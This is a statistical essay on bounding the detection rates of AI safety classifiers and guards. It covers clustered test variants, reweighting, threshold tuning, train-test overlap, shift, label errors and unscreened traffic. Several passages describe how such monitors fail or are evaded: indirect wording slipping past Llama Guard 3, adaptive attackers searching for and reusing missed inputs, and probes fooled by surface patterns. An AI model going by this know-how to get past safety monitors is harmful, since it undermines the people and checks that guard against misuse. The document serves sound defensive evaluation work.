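As with the sampled log of a million requests, the variance of the miss count has two parts, one from which examples are tested and one from how many misses are in the corpus. When half the corpus is tested, each part is 2.5. When the developer tests everything, the first part is zero and the second is 10, so the whole width of the Wilson interval comes from chance in drawing the corpus from its source.

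The main theorem of *Pro-Active Inference*, which concerns the mean of a finite population, requires the tested fraction to stay below 1 because the paper does not cover censuses.

When a test uses fresh draws from the source, the count of misses strays further from its expected value as testing continues, with a standard deviation of 2.2 after 50,000 examples and 3.2 after 100,000. In a fixed corpus with ten misses, the standard deviation is 1.6 halfway through and returns to zero at the end, because the count must finish at ten. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, describe this contrast for panels of AI evaluators that vote on whether to accept an answer. A panel drawn from a fixed list of recorded votes follows the hypergeometric distribution, while a panel of newly run evaluators follows the binomial. In their calculation for 1,500 recorded votes,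 the binomial formula still gave a nonzero chance of error when the panel included every vote.

Lago and colleagues attribute some plausible but incorrect guarantees to treating the two situations as interchangeable. In their own pilot study, 40 runs of language models each voted on 50 hand-picked cases. They limit the results to those 50 because they did not sample them at random.

The hypergeometric distribution depends only on the size of the corpus, the number of misses in it and the number of examples tested, not on the source's miss rate. So once the developer knows that the corpus contains ten misses, the order in which the test found them gives no further information about the source's miss rate.

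### Detectors whose answers vary

Some detectors, especially those built on language models, can give different answers to the same input. Each example i then has its own probability pᵢ of being missed, and the corpus miss rate is the average of these probabilities over the 100,000 examples. A full test only estimates that average, and a second full test might give a different estimate.

Some uncertainty therefore remains, but the binomial formula usually overstates it. The variance of the miss count between runs is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all examples, if the answers are independent. Three detectors with the same corpus miss rate of 1 in 10,000 show how much this can vary:

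| Detector | Average misses per run | Standard deviation between runs | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses the same 10 examples | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Misses each of 20 examples half the time | 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Misses every example 1 time in 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The binomial figure is right only for the last detector. For the other two, it includes differences between examples, which stay the same from run to run.

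After a single run, the corpus rate is still unknown and the binomial variance is an upper limit on the true variance, so the Wilson interval is conservative for the corpus rate in the ordinary sense. A second run makes it possible to estimate the true variance. Suppose the detector misses ten examples in each run, six of them the same. Eight examples then have different results in the two runs, and half that number, 4, estimates the variance of a single run's count. The average of the two runs has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 misses. This estimate is rough because it rests on only eight examples, but it is well below the binomial standard deviation of 3.2.

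Sancibrián's general method works the same way. It separates sampling uncertainty, which disappears when researchers observe the whole population, from measurement uncertainty, which does not. In one example, researchers have test scores for every school in a district, but the scores are noisy measures of school quality. If the true differences between schools and the noise in each school's average contribute equally to the variance, the conventional formula gives twice the correct variance. In simulations, conventional intervals often contained the true value every time.

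The method needs repeated measurements whose errors are not too closely related, so a detector's runs must not share their randomness. Two runs with the same random seed could reproduce the same misses and make the detector look more consistent than it is.

The US standards agency's report NIST AI 800-3 applies this distinction to language models. NIST researchers ran 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated both benchmark accuracy, which corresponds to the corpus rate, and generalized accuracy, which corresponds to the superpopulation rate. One of the methods they compared, the simple average, divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, simple-average intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

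As with detectors, the standard deviation of the question scores includes the differences between questions, which do not matter when the set of questions is fixed. The Wilson interval has the same problem when answers are right or wrong and each question is run once.

NIST found that tasks with similar scores can differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models' answers to each question were more consistent from run to run, but their scores varied more between questions. Simple-average intervals for a fixed benchmark should therefore overstate the uncertainty more for the table problems.

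The interval for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards a point as the number of runs per question grows, but the interval for generalized accuracy does not. If a detector never changes its answers, one full test is enough to shrink the interval for benchmark accuracy to a point.

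## What if many of the examples are variants of one another?

Developers usually build a set of 100,000 harmful examples by collecting a smaller number of requests, or seeds, and multiplying them with templates, paraphrases, translations or a language model. A detector that misses one variant of a seed tends to miss others, so the 100,000 results carry less information than 100,000 independent draws would, and the ordinary Wilson lower bound is too high.

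### Where the variants come from

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act safely, has 1,249 rows built from 152 recorded agent runs. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests language models that help people resist online manipulation, and all its cases are variants of 20 scenario families. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to refuse harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several messages. It generates its harmful conversations by applying five attack methods to a common pool of harmful behaviours.

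The messages within one conversation are also related. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

In the most extreme example, *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges how urgent a patient's message in Kinyarwanda is. A program generated about 7,700 rows a second by wrapping hand-written sentences in different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences. Bayizere counts all 446 variants of one sentence as a single observation, and the project's release check, which counts sentences, returns no verdict on that set.

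If the test examples are random draws from all variants of these seeds, the ordinary bound holds for claims about those variants, as with Metere's attack generator. But developers usually want to make claims about requests that nobody has written yet. For those claims, the seeds are the random draws, so 1,000 seeds with 100 variants each count as 1,000 draws, not 100,000.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Ordinary intervals had about 95 per cent coverage when the sample was 1,200 texts drawn at random from the whole population. Coverage fell to about 65 per cent when the sample was 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each.

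### Correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of related examples, such as the variants of one seed, a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in detection results that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if the results for variants of one seed are no more alike than the results for variants of different seeds, and 1 if the detector always catches or misses all variants of a seed together.

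If the overall miss rate is q and the detector has missed one variant of a seed, the chance that it also misses another variant of that seed is q + ρ(1 − q). When the detection rate is near one, q is tiny, so this chance is almost exactly ρ.

With m variants per seed, the variance of the measured rate is larger than the binomial variance by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

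The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with 10 prompts per cluster and 3.4 with 25. With 100 prompts per cluster, the design effect is 10.9.

Suppose the 100,000 examples in the running example are 1,000 seeds with 100 variants each, and the detector again misses ten. The ordinary formula gives a lower bound of 0.99982 wherever the misses fall. To allow for clustering, the developer can use the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions that come in groups:

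(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples from the same seed. Pairs of misses dominate the sum. If the ten misses come from ten different seeds, there are no pairs of misses from the same seed, and the standard deviation of the count stays at 3.2. If all ten come from one seed, there are 90 ordered pairs of misses, each adding almost 1, so the variance of the count rises from 10 to 100 and the standard deviation from 3.2 to 10.

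| Where the ten misses fall | Design effect | Effective examples | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds, one miss each | 1 | 100,000 | 0.99982 |
| Five seeds, two each | 2 | 50,000 | 0.99977 |
| Two seeds, five each | 5 | 20,000 | 0.99964 |
| One seed, all ten | 10 | 10,000 | 0.99943 |

In the last row, ρ is 9/99, or 0.09, because for each variant the detector missed, it also missed 9 of the other 99 variants of the same seed. The evidence is about as strong as one miss in 10,000 independent examples.

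The estimated design effect in the first row is 0.99 because the misses are spread slightly more evenly than expected by chance. Developers should not use this to claim a larger effective sample size. In its guidance for a national health survey, the CDC, the US public health agency, caps the effective sample size at the actual one. It also withholds a proportion when either size is below 30.

The bounds in the table come from putting the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, a method that *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes for surveys. Miller's interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors, so for rates near one it has the same fault as the Wald interval. For ten misses in one seed, its lower bound is 0.99970, well above the Wilson bound of 0.99943, and its upper bound is above 1.

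Even 0.99943 may be too high, because all the information about ρ comes from a single seed. The calculation assumes that other weak seeds would resemble this one, with about ten misses each. Finding one weak seed in 1,000 is compatible with a true share of weak seeds of up to 5.6 in 1,000. If the detector missed every variant of the other weak seeds, the detection rate could be as low as about 0.994.

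### How large the effect is in practice

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
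| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. MGSM's 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 710, or nearly three per problem, so translations add some information but far less than new problems would.

Benchmarks that a program expands from a few sources can lose much more of their effective sample size. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They estimated an effective sample size of about 130, which implies a ρ of about 0.9. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

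Repeated judgements of a single item are the most extreme case of variants. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing 100 problems from fewer templates. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. Over repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and one version of each, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and ten versions of each. The ordinary 95 per cent interval was about 13.5 points wide in both designs, so its coverage fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

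Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on other questions, then widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the concentrated designs returned to between 93 and 98 per cent. At that ρ, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2 per cent.

Correlations differ greatly between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects, the median correlation ρ within a project was only 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

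None of these studies measured detection rates near 0.9999, so their values of ρ may not apply there. They show that ρ can range from near 0 to about 0.9, depending on how the examples were made and which model was tested.

### When the detector misses nothing

If the detector catches all 100,000 examples, the data contain no information about ρ. Every seed has the same result, which is consistent with both independent variants and variants that are always caught or missed together.

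Suppose the detector misses every variant of 1 seed in 10,000 and catches everything else, so its true rate is 0.9999. A test of 1,000 seeds with 100 variants each would include no weak seed, and so show no misses, about 90 per cent of the time. The ordinary Wilson lower bound for 100,000 examples with no misses is 0.99996, which is above the true rate. The bound would therefore be too high in about 90 per cent of tests, instead of the intended 2.5 per cent at most.

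The safe choice is to set ρ to 1. The effective sample size is then the number of seeds, 1,000, and the bound is 1,000/1,003.84, or 0.9962. The permitted miss rate is about 100 times higher than under independence. Bayizere's rule of counting sentences is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. This can be too strict, because variants with different surface forms can get different answers. In the same project, capital letters changed the predicted urgency of 31.5 per cent of inputs, and a single typing error changed it for 21 per cent.

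A value between 0 and 1 needs a source outside the test. It also needs an assumption about how misses cluster, because ρ does not settle that. The usual model is the beta-binomial, in which each seed has its own miss rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that such a model fitted results on two AI benchmarks markedly better than one without the extra variation, and that standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. For 1,000 seeds, 100 variants each and no misses, the two approaches give these lower bounds:

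| ρ | Effective examples | Wilson bound with effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 50,251 | 0.99992 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 9,174 | 0.99958 | 0.99984 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 | 0.99806 | 0.99929 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9962 | 0.9963 |

The bounds differ most in the middle rows. The beta-binomial model spreads misses over seeds with many different degrees of weakness, so a test has more chances to include one. If the misses are concentrated in a few equally weak seeds, a test is much more likely to come out clean by luck.

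*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that, for repeated attempts at a security task, two models can have the same average success rate and the same correlation between attempts but different chances of at least one success. The effective sample size comes from a variance formula and does not determine the chance of seeing no successes.

With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and a ρ of 0.09, the developer would have a 9 per cent chance of a clean result under the beta-binomial model. If the misses were confined to about 1 seed in 900, all equally weak, the chance would be 33 per cent. Treating the test as 10,000 independent examples gives 37 per cent. An inequality in the same paper implies that this is about the highest possible chance for this rate and correlation.

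Kaur advises against calculating an exact binomial bound from the effective sample size and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial. That is sound advice when there are enough misses to check the model. When there are no misses, the effective sample size seems the better choice for a published minimum, because the resulting bound is close to the worst case for a given ρ.

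### Borrowing a value of ρ

*What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?*, a survey of Japanese schoolchildren for parasitic worms, shows how much the limit can depend on a value of ρ taken from earlier data. The researchers expected few or no infections, so they took a ρ of 0.00068 from stool tests done in 2010. This gave a design effect of 1.07 for clusters of about 102 children. They calculated that if none of 547 children tested positive, the upper limit on prevalence would be 0.58 per cent. But the children were to come from only five prefectures, so with a ρ of 1 they would count as five observations and the limit would be 45 per cent.

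A developer could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the detector that missed more of the same examples. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new one nearly as well as results from ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so an estimate from earlier systems can be wrong for a particular new one.

Another option is to make the current detector less sensitive until it misses enough examples to estimate ρ, but ρ may change with the threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that the same 1,000 rows from a set of documents gave about as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating a score's median, and about as much as 621 for estimating its 95th percentile.

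Rare outcomes often have a lower ρ than common ones. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications of pregnancy, ρ was 0.183 for complications of high blood pressure (prevalence 70 per cent) and 0.005 for uterine rupture (prevalence 0.3 per cent). The design effect for uterine rupture was still 2.1 because the clusters were large. Detectors may not follow this pattern, since a detector could miss nearly every variant of a request in an unfamiliar style. I would treat a ρ measured at a looser threshold as a rough guide and also publish the bound for a ρ of 1.

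### Which remedies work near one

The simplest remedy is to collapse the data to seeds, counting a seed as missed if the detector missed any of its variants. The detection rate for variants cannot be lower than the share of seeds with no misses, so a valid lower bound on that share is also a valid lower bound on the rate. For a clean result this gives 0.9962 again, without any estimate of ρ. When there are misses, the bound can be very strict. Ten misses, each in a different seed, give 0.982, while the table above gives 0.99982 for the same data. The stricter figure is a lower bound on the share of requests for which the detector catches all 100 variants. That share may be the more useful quantity if an attacker can keep rewording a request until something gets through.

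Clustered standard errors need misses in a reasonable number of seeds. With no misses, every term in Miller's formula is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too.

Resampling has the same problem. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole seeds at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the rate each time, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. *AURA-Eval* and *Beyond Detection* both use this method, which suits rates that are not close to 100 per cent. But if no seed has a miss, every resample has a rate of 100 per cent, so the interval is a single point. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

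Resampling seeds also fails when only one seed has misses. If all ten misses are in one seed, that seed is absent from 37 per cent of the resamples and appears more than three times in only 2 per cent. The lower bound is therefore 0.9997, which allows 30 misses in 100,000, while the bound from the effective sample size allows about 57. Qiu found similar failures with few sources: resampling templates gave 85 per cent coverage with ten templates, and resampling software projects gave 53 per cent with two projects and zero with one.

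*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an artificial cluster with one success and one failure before resampling. The method worked well in the paper's simulations, where the true rate was 0.9 and there were at most 50 clusters. It does not work for 1,000 seeds with 100 variants each and no misses. In nearly all resamples, the artificial cluster would appear at most three times and add one miss each time. The lower bound would then be 0.99997, which is higher than the bound for independent examples. An artificial seed with 100 missed variants would give about 0.997, much closer to the worst case.

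Developers who have not yet built the test set can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting more seeds. If ρ is 0.1, a clean result gives a lower bound of 0.9999 with either 4,187 seeds of 100 variants each (about 419,000 examples) or 7,298 seeds of 10 variants each (about 73,000 examples). If ρ could be as high as 1, the same bound requires 38,411 seeds, however many variants each one has.

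## What if the examples were not drawn from the source the claim is about?

Using a larger test, or one with more independent seeds, only makes the estimate of the superpopulation rate more precise. The deployment rate can still be much lower, because adding examples built in the same way doesn't correct the test set's faults.

### Category mix

Suppose all ten misses in the running example fall in one category of request, which makes up 1 per cent of the test set. The detector then missed 10 of the 1,000 examples in that category, or 1 per cent, and caught all 99,000 others. If the same category makes up 20 per cent of the harmful requests in real use, the detector will miss 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent, of all harmful requests. That is twenty times the miss rate measured on the test set, and it lowers the detection rate to 0.998.

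A developer who knows how common each category is in real use can correct for this. Write w for a category's share of real harmful inputs, n for its number of test examples and x for its misses. The estimate is then

deployment miss rate = sum over categories of w × (x/n)

Statisticians call this reweighting. It removes the bias if the shares are right and the test examples in each category resemble the real ones. It also makes the result less certain, because a small part of the test now gets much of the weight. For ten misses in 1,000 examples from one category, the Wilson upper limit on the miss rate is 1.83 per cent, so the deployment rate could be as low as 0.9963 even if the detector catches everything in the other categories.

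Reweighting also lowers the bound for a test with no misses. If the detector had missed nothing in 100,000 examples, the ordinary bound would be 0.99996. After reweighting, the worst case is that every undetected weakness lies in the category with the fewest test examples relative to its share of real traffic. Here that category has 1,000 examples for 20 per cent of the traffic, so the result is about as informative as 5,000 random draws from real traffic with no misses, and the bound is 0.9992.

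The shares are hard to obtain. Developers mostly learn about harmful traffic from the inputs their detectors flag, so a category that a detector often misses looks rarer than it is. If a category is 20 per cent of harmful traffic, and the detector catches half of that category and all other harmful traffic, the category makes up only 11 per cent of the harmful traffic the detector flags.

Categories can be wordings as well as topics. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks in three wordings each, which kept the aim but stated it more or less openly. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard, flagged 15 per cent of the requests in the indirect wording and 94 per cent in the blunt wording. Its detection rate would be 86 per cent on a test set with nine blunt requests for every indirect one, and 23 per cent with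 the reverse mix.

Karne also separated the requests that the protected language model would answer, where misses matter most, from those it would refuse anyway. With the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26 per cent of the requests that the model refused and 4 per cent of those it answered. A detection rate that combines both groups can therefore greatly overstate the protection a detector provides.

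### Bounds for each category

Reweighting is unnecessary if the developer publishes a bound for each category. Readers can then apply their own mix, and the lowest category bound holds for every mix of the tested categories.

The bound for a single category is much lower than the overall bound. A category with 500 examples and no misses has a lower bound of 500/503.84, or 0.9924. If 100,000 examples divide evenly into 20 categories, each has 5,000, and a category with no misses has a bound of 0.9992. Reaching 0.9999 in all 20 would take 38,411 examples in each, or about 768,000 in total, with no misses.

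With many categories, some bounds will be too high by chance. If each of 20 bounds has a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40 per cent. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of categories. That raises z from 1.96 to about 3.02 and lowers the bound for 5,000 examples with no misses from 0.9992 to 0.9982. The correction is unnecessary when none of the 20 categories has a miss, because if any category were worse than its bound, the chance of no misses anywhere would have been below 2.5 per cent.

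The bounds apply only to categories that the test includes. For a category with no examples, the data are compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 1.

### Thresholds and versions tuned on the test set

Many detectors give each input a score and mark it as harmful if the score is above a threshold. A developer might lower the threshold until exactly ten of the 100,000 test examples fall below it, then report a detection rate of 0.9999. The exact bound is still valid, even though the developer used the test set to choose the threshold. The bound is too high only if more than 18.4 in 100,000 examples from the source score below the threshold. That happens only if the test set contains ten or fewer examples from the lowest-scoring 18.4 in 100,000 of the source. The chance of that is 2.5 per cent, the same as if the threshold had been fixed before the test.

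The argument holds only if the developer fixed the number ten in advance and trained the scoring model on other data. It fails if the developer tried several thresholds, compared false alarms and picked the best-looking result, because the number of misses then depends on the search.

Choosing between versions of a detector distorts the bound more. Suppose 20 versions all have a true detection rate of 0.9998, so each misses 20 examples in 100,000 on average. The best of them will typically miss about 12. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is a 35 per cent chance that at least one gets a Wilson lower bound above its true rate, and the developer will publish the one with the highest bound. Real versions tend to miss many of the same examples, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

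The problem is worse still when a detector is repaired using the examples it missed, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with the automatic checks they tested. A detector retrained on its ten misses would probably catch all 100,000 of the same examples, and the bound would rise to 0.99996 even if the detector were no better at catching new ones.

The remedy is again a fresh set of examples, but each set can be used only once. A developer who releases a new version every month and wants a lower bound of 0.9999 for each would need about 461,000 fresh harmful examples a year, assuming the detector misses none.

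### Training data that overlaps the test

Overlap between training and test data can produce a high detection rate without deliberate tuning. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small language model that labels messages in Russian and English as safe or unsafe. The model missed 4 of 4,417 prompt injections in Russian, a recall of 0.999 with a Wilson lower bound of 0.9977.

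Oblakov and colleagues compared every text in their training data with every test example. At least 27.1 per cent of the Russian prompt injections in the test overlapped the training data, and 200 were word-for-word copies with real content. The public collection that supplied the test had also supplied training examples. Removing the overlapping items changed the recall by less than 0.001, since there were only four misses. They still decline to treat the 0.999 as an independent estimate of how well the detector generalises.

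They are right to be cautious. Their scan compared sequences of words within one language, so it could not find a training example that someone had translated or disguised. Items that passed the scan came from the same collection as the ones that failed it and may share their phrasing. On an English translation of the same 4,417 attacks, the recall was 0.88, which means about 530 misses instead of four. (This is not clear evidence of memorisation, because several other guards also did better in Russian.)

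Oblakov and colleagues had also set aside 156 Russian requests before development and tested the finished detector on them once. It missed 9.0 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 5.4 to 14.5 per cent. Most of these requests were jailbreaks, which try to persuade a model to break its rules. The detector caught all 22 of the plain prompt injections, so this test does not directly contradict the 0.999, but 22 detections out of 22 support a lower bound of only 0.85. Those 22 are the only prompt injections in the paper that the researchers kept out of every development decision.

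A test set built from an earlier version's flags contains only inputs that a similar detector has already caught, which biases the measured rate upward. Logs searched with a tool that resembles the detector have the same problem. In Karne's results, 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent, which suggests that detectors share weaknesses. A set made only of past misses gives a rate that is too low.

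### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector that never saw the test examples may still have learned habits of phrasing that the training and test sets share. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that read a language model's activations. They mixed one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, trained a probe on part of the mixture and tested it on a random held-out 20 per cent. Accuracy was above 98 per cent for every model and every pair of collections.

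They then tested the probes on two collections of prompts not used in training. All of these prompts were harmful, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. Across seven language models and two training sets, it ranged from 0 to 43 per cent, a fall of 56 to 99 percentage points, with one probe dropping from 99.4 per cent to zero.

The random 20 per cent met the conditions for a Wilson bound very well. The bound would have been correct for further prompts from the same two collections, but it would not have revealed a problem with a third.

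Wang and colleagues traced the failure to surface patterns. A basic classifier that only counted short sequences of words did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. They also replaced the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar, and the probes still marked 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly.

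These probes had narrow training data, and a developer who trains on many collections should expect smaller falls. But larger commercial guards have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. The model with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. An IBM model scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

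Young suspects that public benchmarks had leaked into the training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts were also harder, since many presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The experiment cannot separate the two causes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the Wilson interval for the new prompts is only 27 to 42 per cent.

Developers may not notice when real traffic moves away from the test data. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that correct labels usually arrive late or never in production, so a classifier can get worse without producing any error signal. Leong tested an alarm that compares recent classifier scores with scores from a reference period. In 800 simulated runs, it detected 86.8 per cent of the changes. When it looked at the latest 100 inputs, detection took about 40 inputs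 on average. However, the simulated changes were drastic, replacing mostly harmless inputs with mostly harmful ones.

The same alarm would be of little use for detecting a change in the fourth decimal of the detection rate. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is harmful and the detection rate falls from 0.9999 to 0.9990, the detector's decision changes for about 1 input in a million.

Reweighting for shifts without clear categories is also fragile. The usual method trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then gives more weight to old inputs that resemble the new. Leong tried this for four safety classifiers. For three, the second classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old input got the same minimum weight and the correction did nothing. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first helped in the one kind of shift where Leong measured it. Leong was trying to correct the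 classifiers' stated confidence, but a reweighted detection rate would depend on the same weights.

### People who search for misses

The miss probability q applies to inputs drawn at random. An attacker trying to get past the detector submits an input, looks at the response, changes the input and tries again. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, so no value of q describes the sequence.

If the detector misses 1 in 10,000 inputs from some source, someone who sends random inputs from that source will need about 10,000 attempts on average to get one through. Someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer, depending on their skill, time and access to the detector. Oblakov and colleagues released their detector for anyone to download, so attackers can search for misses on their own computers. The researchers write that they did not test attacks that adapt to it.

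The second difference is that attackers can reuse successful inputs. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, an input that gets past it once will get past it every time, and the attacker can share it. If repeats of one such input come to make up 0.1 per cent of harmful traffic, the deployment miss rate is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the rate in the running example, even though the superpopulation rate has not changed.

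A Wilson bound is equally hard to interpret when red-teamers wrote the test set to beat the detector. The number of misses then depends on how skilled they were and how long they worked.

The binomial model can be applied to attackers instead of inputs. Suppose a developer recruits 300 people at random from some pool, gives each the same time and access, and none of them succeeds. The Wilson upper limit on the share of people in that pool who would succeed is 1.3 per cent. This is much weaker than 0.9999, and it holds only for that pool and that amount of time and access. Real attackers do not volunteer for such tests, and they may have months to work.

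### Wrong labels

At a detection rate of 0.9999, small errors in the labels can outnumber the measured misses. Suppose a detector has 10 recorded misses in 100,000 harmful examples. Reviewers left another 100 harmful examples, about 0.1 per cent of the total, out of the test set because they wrongly marked them as harmless. If the detector misses those as well, its true detection rate is 0.9989 (110 misses in 100,100). If instead all ten recorded misses were harmless examples wrongly marked as harmful, the detector missed nothing. So a label error rate of 0.1 per cent leaves a range from 0.9989 to 1, about 13 times as wide as the gap between 0.9999 and the Wilson lower bound.

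A detector is likely to miss the examples that reviewers mislabel, because subtle requests are hard for both. Their errors overlap more when a language model did the labelling or when the detector was trained on the same reviewers' labels.

Developers often check the recorded misses by hand and remove those that turn out to be harmless. This is reasonable, but it can only raise the detection rate. Reviewers may also have marked some harmful examples as harmless, and any of these that the detector passed are not counted as misses. Developers will find them only if they also check a sample of the passed examples that were marked harmless.

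Human agreement on harmfulness is far below 99.99 per cent. Oblakov and colleagues list figures for other safety datasets, including about 74 per cent agreement for Aegis. For Young's 145 new prompts, the annotators' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was very high at 0.89. If each annotator marked about 135 of the prompts as harmful, that kappa corresponds to disagreement on about two prompts, or 1.4 per cent, which is 140 times the miss rate in the running example. A rate of 0.9999 therefore makes sense only for examples clear enough for nearly everyone to agree on, and a developer who drops the disputed ones should say that the rate excludes them.

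### Harmful material that never enters the set

If 1 per cent of harmful material never enters the test set and the detector catches half of it, the true detection rate is 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.9949. The miss rate is then 51 times the measured one. The true detection rate would stay above the published bound of 0.99982 only if the missing share were less than about 1.7 in 10,000.

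The test examples may leave out traffic that the detector never screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests arrives by an unscreened route like this, the detection rate in deployment cannot exceed 0.999, however well the classifiers do in tests.

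Incomplete sets are also common when developers measure one classifier against another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a comparison. Anthropic's self-assessment method uses a short instruction to have Claude judge, right after it responds, whether the conversation may be harmful. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

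The 78 per cent is the share of the stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment also caught, and the stronger classifier may miss some harmful conversations. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of all harmful conversations and its flags are all correct. Self-assessment then catches 0.9 × 0.78, or 70 per cent, of all harmful conversations, plus any it catches among the other 10 per cent, so its true recall is between 70 and 80 per cent. If some of the stronger classifier's flags are false alarms, self-assessment may have been right not to flag some of the remaining 22 per cent.

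There is some evidence that existing flags are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Recall measured against those other methods would have left that misuse out of both the numerator and the denominator. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges self-assessment may also miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around safeguards.

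No interval around the 78 per cent would account for any of this. Enough conversations would shrink the interval to a point, but the estimate would still be a rate of agreement with another classifier.

### Audits of unflagged traffic

To find out what a detector misses in real use, someone has to label a random sample of the traffic it didn't flag. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) works out the statistics for monitoring classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel or invoices. In its example, human editors label 5,000 random emails, of which 246 belong to the category. The classifier found 138 of those, for a recall of 56.1 per cent, plus or minus 6.2 points. The margin depends on the 246 emails in the category, and the other 4,754 barely narrow it.

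Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately can be more efficient. Write k for the number of flagged messages divided by the number of unflagged ones, π₁ for the share of flagged messages that are truly positive and π₀ for the share of unflagged messages that are. Then

recall = 1 / (1 + (1/k) × (π₀/π₁))

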